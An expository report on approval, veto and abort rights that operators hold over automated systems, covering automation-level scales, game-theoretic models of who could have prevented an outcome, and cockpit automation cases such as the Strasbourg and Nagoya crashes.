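# Approval, veto and abort authority over automated systems, and what it makes operators responsible for

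## Three kinds of human authority and what responsibility means

Automated systems are machines and programs that watch, decide or act in place of people. Most still have an operator, a person in charge who can permit, forbid or stop some of what the system does. Engineers have classified these powers since the 1970s. Lawyers and philosophers are also interested in them, because an operator's power over an outcome affects whether the operator is responsible for it.

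Few real systems run entirely by hand or entirely by themselves. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's remark that all-or-nothing control is the exception, and that systems which leave the operator no function at all are rare. The operator's authority usually takes one of three forms. Under an approval right, the system may not act until the operator says yes. Under a veto right, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it within a set time. An abort right lets the operator stop an action already under way, but only the part that remains.

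### One file, three rights

Suppose a clean-up program on a company's server wrongly marks the only copy of 1,000 customer records as obsolete while the operator is at lunch.

Suppose a program is about to delete a file of 1,000 records while its operator is away from her desk for an hour. If she has an approval right, a message with Yes and No buttons stays on her screen until she answers, so the file is intact when she returns. If she has a veto right, the message says that the file will be deleted in thirty seconds unless someone presses Cancel, and the file is gone when she returns. If she has an abort right, the program starts deleting ten records a second at once and displays a Stop button. At her desk, she could have pressed Stop after forty seconds and saved 600 records, but in her absence the program deletes them all in under two minutes.

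The program makes the same mistake in all three cases, but the cases differ in when the operator can act and in the default, meaning what happens if she does nothing. Under the approval right, the records are lost only if she mistakenly approves the action. Under the veto and abort rights, they are lost if she is absent.

An approval right guards against wrong actions, but it also lets an absent or slow operator block the right ones, so it is not always the safer arrangement. If the file had carried a virus that was spreading through the network, waiting for approval would have been the worst of the three. The rights can also be combined, since a program can ask first and still have a Stop button.

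### The ten-level scale

Engineers usually order such arrangements by a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control remote underwater vehicles equipped with manipulator arms and sensors. The original scale has ten levels, ordered by how much the computer does. Later versions run from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human. The quoted phrases below come from the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, as Gawron (2019) reproduces it in *Automation in Aviation*.

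| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing | Operator's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | Nothing happens | The operator does the work |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then one | Nothing happens | The operator chooses and acts |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approved" | Nothing happens | Approval |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The action goes ahead | Veto |
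| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The action goes ahead | Abort, if anything is left to stop |
| 8–9 | Informs the human only on request, or only if the computer so decides | The action goes ahead | Abort, if the operator finds out in time |
| 10 | Acts autonomously and ignores the human | The action goes ahead | None |

The default changes between levels 5 and 6. Pilots call the approval side "management by consent" and use "management by exception" for a family of arrangements that includes the veto.

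The abort right fits the scale badly because a level number alone does not show whether the right exists. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ in what the operator learns, and their definitions do not specify whether the operator can still interrupt anything. An email program that sends a message and then reports that it was sent is at level 7, and there is nothing left to abort. A robot arm that starts a ten-second movement and lights a lamp is also at level 7, but a stop button there is very useful.

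The bottom of the scale has also changed. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scale as having a human do the whole process until the computer takes over to carry out the decision, whereas in later versions the computer gives no help at level 1. Anyone who cites a level by number should say which version they mean.

People still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of data-analysis tools in which person and software take turns, sorted its systems by the ten levels and found only five in use. At the highest of these five, the software acts and then informs the user. One surveyed tool groups documents into topics. It proposes merging or splitting a group, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change when the user clicks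 accept. The review rightly classes this as action upon human approval, because a time limit gives the user a veto right only if the software goes ahead when the user doesn't respond.

The level of automation also seems to affect how well people perform. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) compared five modes: no automation, decision support, a mode where the system acts once the human concurs, a mode where the human can only veto, and full automation. Gawron reports that the percentage of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. This is only one study, and it examined what happens around a failure of the automation rather than during normal operation. Still, it gives designers a reason not to assume that operators will be equally alert whichever right they are given.

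### A level for each stage

A single automation level for a whole system hides differences between its parts, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have a different level of automation.

The clean-up program shows how high automation early in a process can undermine an approval right later in it. The program scans the server and ranks the files by when somebody last opened them, so the gathering and analysis of information are almost wholly automatic. It pauses for the operator's Yes only at the decision stage. Suppose the message shows her a file name and a date, but not whether a backup exists. She can refuse, but she can't tell from the screen whether this file is any different from the hundreds of useless ones she approved last week.

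Authority also moves over time. Hawley and colleagues take from Sheridan a distinction between sharing control, where human and computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trading control, where the computer backs the human up or takes over entirely. Trading requires deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back. A driver who turns on cruise control makes a limited trade, giving up the pedal but keeping the steering, and can take the pedal back at any moment. An operator who switches the clean-up program from "ask me" to "automatic" before going to lunch has also decided to hand over control. An inquiry that examines only the moment of deletion will find that she had no power then, and will miss that she gave it away an hour earlier.

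### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the lost records?" is four questions, and people often answer one of them while believing that they have answered another.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the loss. The clean-up program is causally responsible as a storm is responsible for a fallen tree, and the operator is part of the cause too if she pressed Yes. Role responsibility comes with a job. If looking after the server is her task, the file was her responsibility whether or not anything happened to it. Legal responsibility concerns who must by law pay compensation or take a penalty, and it may fall on the company even if every employee behaved sensibly. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, or praise when things go well.

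Automation tends to separate these kinds of responsibility. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". This is responsibility that comes with the role. An operator's causal contribution shrinks as the machine takes over the work, while the job description stays the same or grows. When something goes wrong, the operator on duty is the easiest person to find, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether she could have done anything about it.

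### Could the operator have done otherwise?

People who have done harm often defend themselves by saying "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), these excuses rely on the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt named this the principle of alternative possibilities.

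If the principle is right, a system's design largely determines whom people can fairly blame afterwards. Approval, veto and abort rights each give the operator a way to do otherwise. If those rights are removed or made impossible to use, "there was nothing I could do" becomes a good excuse. An engineer who moves a program from level 5 to level 7 therefore changes who could be at fault as well as the workload. However, the operator's ability to press Cancel is necessary but not sufficient for blaming her, since she may have had excellent reasons to trust the program.

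Writers often call this Frankfurt's principle, although he introduced it to argue that it is false. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, begins with a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, and then receives a threat so harsh that it would have made him do it anyway. If he acts on his earlier decision and not out of fear, the threat does not seem to reduce his responsibility. A defender of the principle can reply that the man was still free to defy the threat and suffer for it. Frankfurt's next example removes that freedom. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and watches him. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide for it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides on the action by himself, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet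 he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

Critics have objected to the mechanism. Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as the twitch of the face Frankfurt suggests. According to the "flicker of freedom" reply, set out in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, it is still up to Jones whether the sign occurs, so he keeps a slight alternative. David Widerker and Robert Kane argued that cases of this type are fundamentally flawed, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) responds with a new example designed to avoid their objections. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

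Frankfurt remarks in a footnote that a machine could play Black's part, which makes the puzzle relevant to automated systems. Suppose the No button on the operator's screen is dead, so the file of records will be deleted whichever button she presses. She does not know this, and she presses Yes because she wants to be rid of the records for reasons of her own. Under the principle of alternative possibilities, she is not responsible for the loss. Frankfurt would hold that she is, and it is hard to disagree with him. The flicker reply is of some use here, because she could at least have pressed No, and a log of that refusal would have counted in her favor when people judged her, even though the records would still have been deleted.

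The case is different when the operator has a veto. Suppose the Cancel button is dead, and the operator watches the countdown, hoping the file will be deleted, and does nothing. Frankfurt's argument depended on Jones's own decision producing the act, but the operator's decision doesn't produce the deletion, which the program was going to carry out anyway. One may think badly of what she was willing to let happen, but it is much harder to hold her responsible for the loss itself. The counterexample therefore seems to have most force against the principle where the operator has to act for the harm to occur, and much less where the harm occurs unless she acts. Most of the disputed cases in automation are of the second kind.

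Frankfurt also proposed a replacement, under which a person escapes moral responsibility if he acted "only because he could not have done otherwise". This would excuse an operator who presses Yes solely because she knows that No does not work, but not the one who wanted the records gone. In actual accidents the two principles will mostly lead to the same judgment, because operators seldom want a crash, and those with no means of preventing one normally fail to prevent it for that reason alone. The ability to prevent the outcome is therefore a reasonable working test, though Frankfurt's case shows that it can fail. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe computer scientists' formal version of the test, which requires that a person at some point had a strategy that prevents the outcome and, where information is incomplete, knew which strategy it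 was.

### Four questions for any system

An operator may have the right on paper to approve, veto or abort an action without being able to use it effectively. Whether she can depends partly on what the system does by default, how long she has to act, what she can know in that time, and what harm is already done by the time she can act. These factors overlap with the conditions that the roboticist Noel Sharkey sets in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which include awareness of the situation, enough time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack.

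The default comes first because it determines what an operator's silence means. Under an approval right, somebody must approve a harmful action before it happens, so there is always a person whose reasons one can examine. Under a veto right, a silent operator may have agreed with the action or may have been looking at another screen, and the record of events will look the same in both cases.

Whether a veto window is long enough depends on what the operator has to do in it. Thirty seconds is enough to press a button, but if she needs ten seconds to notice the message and forty to find out whether a backup exists, she can only guess whether to veto.

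The operator's job is to stop the bad deletions and let the good ones through, so she needs to know enough to tell them apart. She could save the file without knowing anything about it by pressing Cancel every time, but then she might as well switch the program off. Hawley and colleagues use Endsley's term situational awareness for what this ability requires, which is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. They warn that badly implemented automation can make this awareness harder to maintain.

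Harm done before the operator can act is mainly a problem for abort rights. If a process is deleting 1,000 records at ten a second, an operator who takes two seconds to stop it cannot save the first twenty, however diligent she is, so she can be responsible for at most the other 980. Sometimes saving part of the data doesn't help, because half of a database may be as useless as none of it. Stopping a process midway can also leave things worse than letting it finish, in which case she can only choose between two harms.

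## Two keys to launch a missile: a formal model of who could have prevented an outcome

It is hard to tell whether an operator could have prevented a harm when several people, or a person and a machine, can each affect the outcome. Computer scientists therefore draw the decision as a tree, with a branch for every possible move, and check who could have prevented the outcome. The launch procedure for a nuclear missile is a good first example because it is small and everyone involved can refuse.

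### The two-person rule

The Minuteman II was an American intercontinental ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead. Under its launch procedure, the two-person rule, only the President can authorise a launch. When the order reaches the launch site, the crew strap themselves into their chairs and two officers turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. Naumov and Tao model the procedure as a tree:

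```
u1  President
 ├── withholds the order ................ v1  no launch
 └── gives the order
      u2  Officers A and B, at the same time
       ├── at least one does not turn ... v2  no launch
       └── both turn their keys ......... v3  launch
```

In reality a second pair of officers at another site must turn their keys too, but this doesn't change who is responsible.

The tree gives "could have prevented" a precise meaning. An agent can force an outcome from a node if the agent has a way of playing on from there that leads to the outcome whatever everyone else does. Naumov and Tao write $win_a(o)$ for the set of nodes from which agent $a$ can force outcome $o$. They build the set from the ends of the tree backwards, a method that game theorists call backward induction:

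1. Put in every end point where the outcome is $o$.
2. Add a decision node if agent $a$ has an action there after which every possible next node is already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no further node qualifies.

For officer A and the outcome "no launch", the set starts with the end points v1 and v2. Node u2 joins because officer A can leave the key alone there, after which only v2 can follow. Officer A has nothing to decide at u1, but u1 also joins because both possible next nodes are already in the set. The President's set is smaller. It includes u1, where the President can withhold the order, but not u2, where only the officers decide and the tree has no move for recalling the order.

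| Agent | Can force "no launch" from | Can force "launch" from |
|---|---|---|
| President | u1, v1, v2 | v3 |
| Officer A | u1, u2, v1, v2 | v3 |
| Officer B | u1, u2, v1, v2 | v3 |

An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if the path to it includes at least one decision node where the agent could have forced the opposite outcome. The path to a launch runs through nodes u1 and u2. The President could have prevented the launch at u1, and each officer could have prevented it at either node, so all three are responsible. The definition doesn't divide responsibility into shares, so the presence of the other two doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility.

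Responsibility for a failure to launch is very different, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Nobody can force a launch from any decision node, since the President depends on both officers and each officer depends on the other. If an enemy attacks and the President never gives the order, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the lack of a retaliatory strike. The same is true of v2, where the order arrives and an officer refuses. These outcomes form a responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure with full information avoids such gaps only if every path includes a point where one person can force either outcome, so the gaps are common.

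The result at v2 is hard to accept if officer B turned the key and officer A did not, because in hindsight officer A's refusal prevented the launch. The definition does not use hindsight, because officer A could not count on officer B at the time. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines a weaker notion, causal backward responsibility, under which an agent is responsible if a different plan by that agent would have changed the result while everyone else's plan stayed the same. Under this notion, officer A is responsible for the failed launch. If both officers refuse, neither is responsible alone, since one turned key would not have launched the missile, but they are responsible as a pair.

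### Who settled the matter

The President who never gives the order does seem responsible for something. Naumov and Tao say the President is responsible for "seeing to it" that no strike takes place, which is a different form of responsibility. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) defines this form using a case from Montana.

In 1984 a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison without parole for murder. His attorney asked for executive clemency in 2014. Under the procedure of the time, a state board either denied the petition or recommended it to the Governor, who could then grant or refuse it. The procedure had three possible endings:

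- The Board denies the petition, and Beach stays in prison.
- The Board recommends clemency, the Governor refuses, and Beach stays in prison.
- The Board recommends clemency, the Governor grants it, and Beach goes free.

If Beach goes free, both the Board and the Governor are counterfactually responsible, because either could have kept him in prison. If the Governor refuses, the Governor alone is responsible, because at that point the Governor could have released Beach and nobody else could have stopped it. If the Board denies the petition, nobody is counterfactually responsible, since the Board could not have guaranteed his release and the Governor never got to decide.

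Yet the Board plainly kept him in prison. On Shi's definition, an agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if the agent could guarantee it from the start, kept that power throughout, and made the move that ruled out the last alternative. The Board meets these conditions when it denies the petition, and the Governor does when refusing.

Shi's definition of seeing to an outcome requires both lasting power over it and the final move. Without the final-move requirement, the Governor would be responsible for a denial by the Board despite doing nothing, because the Governor had the power to keep Beach in prison all along. Without the lasting-power requirement, a doctor who leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and cures him on the seventh would deserve credit for seeing to the cure, although the patient might have died before then. Likewise, the Governor is not responsible for seeing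 to Beach's release, because the Board could have denied the petition first. Both notions are necessary, and Shi proves that neither can express the other.

The order of the decisions also matters. If the Governor decided first and the Board second, Beach would still need both to approve his release. But the Governor would no longer be counterfactually responsible for keeping him in prison, while a Board that blocked a release the Governor had approved would be. Whoever decides last knows what everyone else has decided, so they cannot claim that the result depended on someone else.

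Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, show the same effect with two factories on a river. Each factory has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish live, so nobody is counterfactually responsible if the fish die. If factory B decides second and sees that factory A has kept its pollutant, factory B can save the fish, and is responsible if it dumps anyway. A gap remains, because nobody is responsible when factory A dumps. Jiang and Naumov point out that road traffic works the same way, since give-way signs and priority rules put drivers in an order that makes a particular driver responsible for a collision.

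The missile officers could also act in sequence. If officer B decided after seeing officer A turn a key, B could either launch the missile or prevent the launch, so a refusal by B would no longer leave a responsibility gap. If A refused, still nobody would be counterfactually responsible, but A would have seen to it that the missile was not launched.

Shi proves that if only two agents are involved and they move one at a time, somebody is always responsible in at least one of the two senses for any outcome that was not inevitable. With three agents this can fail, and in Beach's case it nearly did. In December 2014 a legislator introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided, so the Legislature now moved first. If it had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied the petition, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. Before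 the Legislature voted, the Board no longer had the power to keep him there, because the Legislature might pass the bill. The Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor released Beach that November.

### One machine and one operator

The same definitions apply to the program that is about to delete the only copy of a file. The trees below were derived for this report and do not appear in the papers. The first ones cover the approval and veto rights and assume that the operator is at her desk, pays attention and knows everything about the file.

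```
Program
 ├── leaves the file alone .............. no harm
 └── proposes or announces the deletion
      Operator
       ├── No (approval) or Cancel (veto) ....... no harm
       └── Yes (approval) or silence (veto) ..... harm
```

Approval and veto rights have the same game tree, except for the names of the operator's moves. She can force "no harm" from every decision node, so if the file disappears, she is counterfactually responsible under either right. The default makes no difference for this operator because she makes a choice every time, and silence is one of her moves.

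This case also has the same tree as the Montana example, with the program in place of the Board, the operator in place of the Governor, and the deletion in place of the release. Shi's results therefore apply here. If the operator stops the deletion, she has seen to it that the file survives. If she allows it, she is counterfactually responsible for the loss, but she has not seen to it that the file is lost, because the program might have left the file alone.

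The program also counts as counterfactually responsible, because the tree has a branch where it proposes nothing. Few people would want to blame a clean-up program for that, and Naumov and Tao treat whether a machine can be a moral agent as a separate question from the one they study. The results below count only the humans.

### The operator goes to lunch

Representing the operator's absence in the tree requires a move that nobody chooses. Baier and colleagues include a player called Nature that moves at random, and its move after the program's proposal can determine whether the operator is at her desk.

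Under an approval right, the file stays intact if the operator is absent, and she can press No if she is present. She can therefore still guarantee "no harm" from every node, and the file is lost only if she presses Yes.

Under a veto right, the branch where the operator is absent ends in harm. Backward induction therefore removes Nature's node from the set of nodes from which she can ensure that the harm is avoided, because one branch from it leads to a deletion she cannot stop. It also removes the program's node. The only node left on the path to the harm is the one where she is at her desk with the countdown running. She is counterfactually responsible if she was there and stayed silent, but if she was away, no human is.

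The chance that the operator will be away also reduces her credit for saving the file. If she is present and presses Cancel, she is still counterfactually responsible for saving it, because she could have let it be lost. But she no longer counts as having seen to it that the file was saved, because from the start she might have been away. Under an approval right, she is counterfactually responsible and also counts as having seen to it.

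An approval right also leaves a gap in responsibility, but for inaction, as in the failed retaliatory strike. If a file awaiting her approval for deletion carries a virus, nobody is responsible for the delay, because she couldn't have approved the deletion from the canteen and the program couldn't have deleted the file without her.

The model should attribute an absence to Nature only if nobody chose it. If the operator switched on automatic deletion and then decided to leave, the tree needs an earlier node where she chooses between staying and leaving. From that node she could have forced "no harm" by staying and pressing Cancel, so she is counterfactually responsible. If her manager left the desk unstaffed, the earlier node belongs to the manager. Much of the argument after a real accident will be about who made that earlier choice.

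Inattention is harder to model than absence. In the driver-assistance example in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025), a factor outside the model determines whether the driver is paying attention. A distracted driver does not brake for an obstacle, but the assistant does, and the car stops. When Kerkhove and colleagues turn this into a game, the distracted driver can still choose to brake, so if the assistant failed, the driver would count as a cause of the crash. A designer who models distraction this way treats it as something the driver did, while one who uses Nature's move treats it as something that took away the driver's options. The second seems right for someone who has fainted, and the first for someone reading messages on a phone. It is hard to say which is right for an operator who has watched an uneventful screen for eight hours.

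The gap closes if the program and the operator count as one agent, the company. The company can always prevent the harm by not running the program, so it is counterfactually responsible whether or not the operator was there. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) studies this kind of merger, again using factories, and finds that combining several decisions in one agency often removes a gap, but not always. In one of its arrangements, a company that controls two factories can guarantee that the fish die but cannot save them on every path. A merger also leaves open which person inside the company should answer for the loss.

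### Stopping what remains

Under an abort right, some of the harm happens before the operator can act. If she needs two seconds to react to the program that deletes ten records a second, it deletes 20 of the 1,000 records before she reaches her first decision node.

Whether she is responsible now depends on the outcome in question. At least one record is already gone at her first node, so she could not have prevented that. She could have prevented the loss of more than 20 records by pressing Stop at once. If she presses it only after forty seconds, 400 records are gone, and she is counterfactually responsible for the loss of more than 20. Nobody is responsible for the loss of all the records, because that never happened.

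In general, let $h$ be the harm already done at the earliest moment when she could stop the process, and let $L$ be the harm when it actually ends. She is responsible for the outcome "the harm is greater than $k$" exactly when

$$h \le k < L.$$

Here $h = 20$ and $L = 400$, so this covers every threshold from 20 to 399. If the database becomes useless once more than ten records are missing, then $k = 10$ and she is not responsible for ruining it, although she watched for 38 seconds longer than she needed to. If it becomes useless only once more than 100 records are missing, the same delay makes her responsible for ruining it.

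An investigator can therefore reach either verdict by choosing how to describe the damage. Jiang and Naumov's models avoid this by starting with a deontic constraint, a formula that defines which combinations of actions are acceptable. In one version, the fish die only if both factories dump, and the constraint forbids only that combination. In another, one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish, and the constraint forbids any dumping. An organisation could do the same for its clean-up program by writing down, before anyone runs it, how many lost records count as a failure.

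The abort right also gives the program a power it lacks under the other two arrangements when the operator is at her desk. Because it can start without asking, it can guarantee the loss of the first 20 records, whatever she does. In Shi's terms, the program can see to harm rather than only propose it.

### Knowing which move works

So far, the operator has known everything about the file. Most operators don't, and the definitions need a change to allow for that.

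Naumov and Tao give the example of drawing straws, which decided a tied council election in Northumberland, England, in 2017. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot see which is which, and Bob picks one. However she holds them, one of his two choices would win, so by backward induction he could have forced a win. The plain definition therefore makes him responsible if he loses, which is absurd.

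*Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a case with higher stakes. A self-driving truck has lost its brakes and is about to run through an intersection. A driver coming the other way sees its warning lights but can't judge its speed. She knows that either braking or accelerating will avoid the collision, but not which one. She brakes, which is the wrong choice. A court would probably not hold her responsible. If a self-driving car in her place received the truck's exact speed in a distress signal, it would know that it had to accelerate, and under Naumov and Tao's definition it would be to blame for braking.

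The change requires the agent to have a known strategy, meaning a course of action that works in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The driver has no such strategy, because braking fails in one of the two situations she cannot tell apart and accelerating fails in the other.

Researchers disagree about how to formalize who could have prevented an outcome. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) hold a group responsible if it was able to preclude the outcome "given their knowledge". In their main example, four leaders visit a king. Two carry poison, 1 gram and 3 grams, and the other two carry an antidote, 3 grams and 5 grams. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 grams of either left over will kill. The poisoners get access to the king's wine first, and nobody sees what anyone else does.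 All four add everything they have, and the 4 grams of antidote left over kill the king.

No leader could have saved the king alone. The two leaders with the antidote could have saved him together, because if the one with 3 grams had used his and the other had held back, the wine would have been safe whatever the poisoners did. The leader with 1 gram of poison and the one with 3 grams of antidote do not count as a responsible pair, because they did not know that the other poisoner would act. If they had known, they could have saved the king by holding back.

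Baier and colleagues object that the formal definition behind this example is too lenient about what an agent must know. It requires a plan to prescribe the same action in all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart, but the plan has to succeed only in the actual one. "Always take the left straw" is such a plan, so if the left straw happened to be the winning one, Bob is responsible for losing. They instead require the plan to succeed in every situation that looks the same to the agent. This stricter rule is better for judging operators, because the lenient one treats a lucky guess they failed to make as something they should have known.

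Naumov and Tao (2025) also require success in all the situations that look alike to the agent, but they let her pass through a stretch where she doesn't know what to do, as long as every action she could take there leads to a point from which she can reach the outcome. They allow this because some procedures make people set aside what they know, as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a piece of evidence. The simpler rule, without this exception, is enough for an operator who remembers what she has done.

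### The trouble with always refusing

The known-strategy requirement should protect an operator whose screen shows too little, but it gives her no protection when applied to the file.

When the screen shows only a file's name and date, the operator cannot tell an only copy from a useless duplicate. The harm is the loss of an only copy, and if she presses No, no only copy is lost, whichever kind of file it is. Because "press No" works in every situation she cannot tell apart, it is a known strategy against the harm. The same holds for Cancel under a veto right. She is therefore counterfactually responsible for every wrong deletion that goes through while she is at her desk, however bad the screen is.

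The driver at the intersection escapes responsibility because neither pedal is safe in every case. An operator with a working No button always has a safe move, because the model includes no harm from refusing. If refusing leaves a file in place and the disk fills up, the model doesn't include that as an outcome.

The model can fix this by counting wrong refusals as failures too, so that failure means either that the program deletes an only copy or that a useless duplicate stays on the server. Pressing No then fails for duplicates, and pressing Yes fails for only copies. If the operator can't tell which kind of file she has been asked about, she has no known strategy for avoiding failure and is not responsible for it. If the screen shows whether a backup exists, she does have a known strategy, which is to approve deleting the duplicates and refuse the rest, and she is responsible if she gets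 it wrong.

Approval and veto also differ here for an attentive operator. Suppose checking for a backup takes forty seconds. Under an approval right, she can check before she answers, so she has a known strategy against both kinds of failure. Under a veto right with a thirty-second countdown, the window closes before she can tell the two cases apart. A countdown that is too short therefore affects her responsibility in the same way as a screen that leaves out the backup.

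The table gathers the results. The entries marked "derived here" apply the published definitions to the operator trees.

| Case | Outcome | Humans counterfactually responsible | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Launch | President and both officers | Naumov and Tao |
| Two-person rule | No launch | None | Naumov and Tao |
| Clemency, Board first | Beach goes free | Board and Governor | Shi |
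| Clemency, Board first | Governor refuses | Governor | Shi |
| Clemency, Board first | Board denies | None, but the Board saw to it | Shi |
| Approval or veto, attentive operator with full information | Harm | Operator | Derived here |
| Approval, operator absent | No harm, but useful actions wait | None | Derived here |
| Veto, operator absent | Harm | None | Derived here |
| Abort, attentive operator | Harm done before she can react | None | Derived here |
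| Abort, attentive operator who stops late or never | Harm beyond that | Operator | Derived here |
| Approval or veto, uninformative screen | Loss of an only copy | Operator, since she could always refuse | Derived here |
| Approval or veto, uninformative screen | Loss of an only copy, or a duplicate kept | None | Derived here |
| Approval, time to check for a backup | Loss of an only copy, or a duplicate kept | Operator | Derived here |
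| Veto, window too short to check | Loss of an only copy, or a duplicate kept | None | Derived here |

The remedy goes too far if it counts a leftover duplicate as a failure as serious as a lost original, because it then excuses an operator who approves everything blindly if her screen is bad enough. If an only copy is worth a million dollars and a duplicate takes up a cent's worth of disk space, she should refuse until somebody improves the screen, and "I couldn't tell" is a poor excuse for pressing Yes. How many useful actions must go through therefore depends on what is at stake, and backward induction cannot determine that number. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) comes closest to this problem, since it considers responsibility when more than one value matters. It builds on a basic notion of allowing an outcome to happen. As the paper acknowledges, applying this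 notion after the fact requires full knowledge of everyone's strategies, which is hard to obtain when some of the agents are human.

### Buttons that sometimes fail

The definitions of preventive ability and of a known strategy both require a guarantee, which is a problem when the equipment is imperfect. If a Cancel button fails at random once in a hundred times, a chance move follows the operator's press, and one of its branches ends in harm. She can no longer guarantee "no harm" from any node, so she is never counterfactually responsible for a deletion, even if she watched the countdown and did nothing. Very few real buttons are reliable enough to avoid this problem. An approval right avoids it because the file survives if she does nothing, so a No button that fails does no damage.

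Causal responsibility, as Baier and colleagues define it, avoids part of this problem. It holds fixed the other agents' plans and the actual outcomes of chance events. If the button was working that day, pressing it would have saved the file, so the operator who did not press it is causally responsible. But the definition ignores what she knew. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman who had it bears all the causal responsibility.

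Newer work includes probability in the definitions themselves. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, propose a logic that combines probability with strategic power, time and knowledge. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two vehicles that collide after both follow a plan with some chance of not braking. It suggests that the vehicle that could have avoided the collision entirely should bear more of the responsibility. The natural reading for the operator with the unreliable button is that she should answer for the risk she could have removed, which is 99% of it.

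## Airline flight decks: management by consent and management by exception

In the game trees for missiles and deleted files, an operator who presses Yes knows what will happen next. Airline pilots are a good check on that assumption because they train for years, work in pairs and routinely approve what a computer is about to do. If they often approve the wrong thing, an office worker answering a pop-up message is unlikely to do better.

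The terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" come from Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA's Ames Research Center. Billings ranked the ways of flying an aircraft by how involved the pilot is, from direct manual control to autonomous operation. Both terms describe modes towards the autonomous end. Under management by consent, the automation needs the pilot's approval to act, while under management by exception it acts without needing approval and the pilot can stop or reverse what it does.

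Billings wanted human-centred automation, which he defined as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives" (quoted by a National Academies panel on air traffic control). In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) reviewed what had gone wrong in highly automated aircraft and turned the idea into guidelines. He argued that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and must therefore be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which requires it to behave predictably.

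### A clearance and a mode change

Air traffic controllers issue clearances, such as permission to descend to a certain altitude. They traditionally do this by radio, but they can also send clearances as text over a data link. In a consent design, the text appears on a cockpit screen. Once a pilot accepts it, the system loads the new altitude or route into the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, and into the panel where pilots set the autopilot's targets. If nobody accepts the message, the aircraft continues as before.

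The autopilot's mode changes are an example of management by exception. When a climbing airliner nears the altitude the pilots selected, the autopilot switches by itself from climbing to levelling off, and a short label on the flight display changes. The pilots nearly always want this. If they don't, they have to notice the label, work out what it means and select another mode.

Pilots often lose track of modes. "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" (Sarter and Woods, 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) is about this problem. The same input can have very different effects in different modes. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees, but in the active mode their input commanded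 a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough either. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down to land. The pilots had the authority to overrule the autopilot, but the A300's design at the time did not let them do so by pushing against it. They needed to disconnect it, and they never worked out what was opposing them. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

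### What pilots say they want

Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, and the psychologist Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point, and many complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

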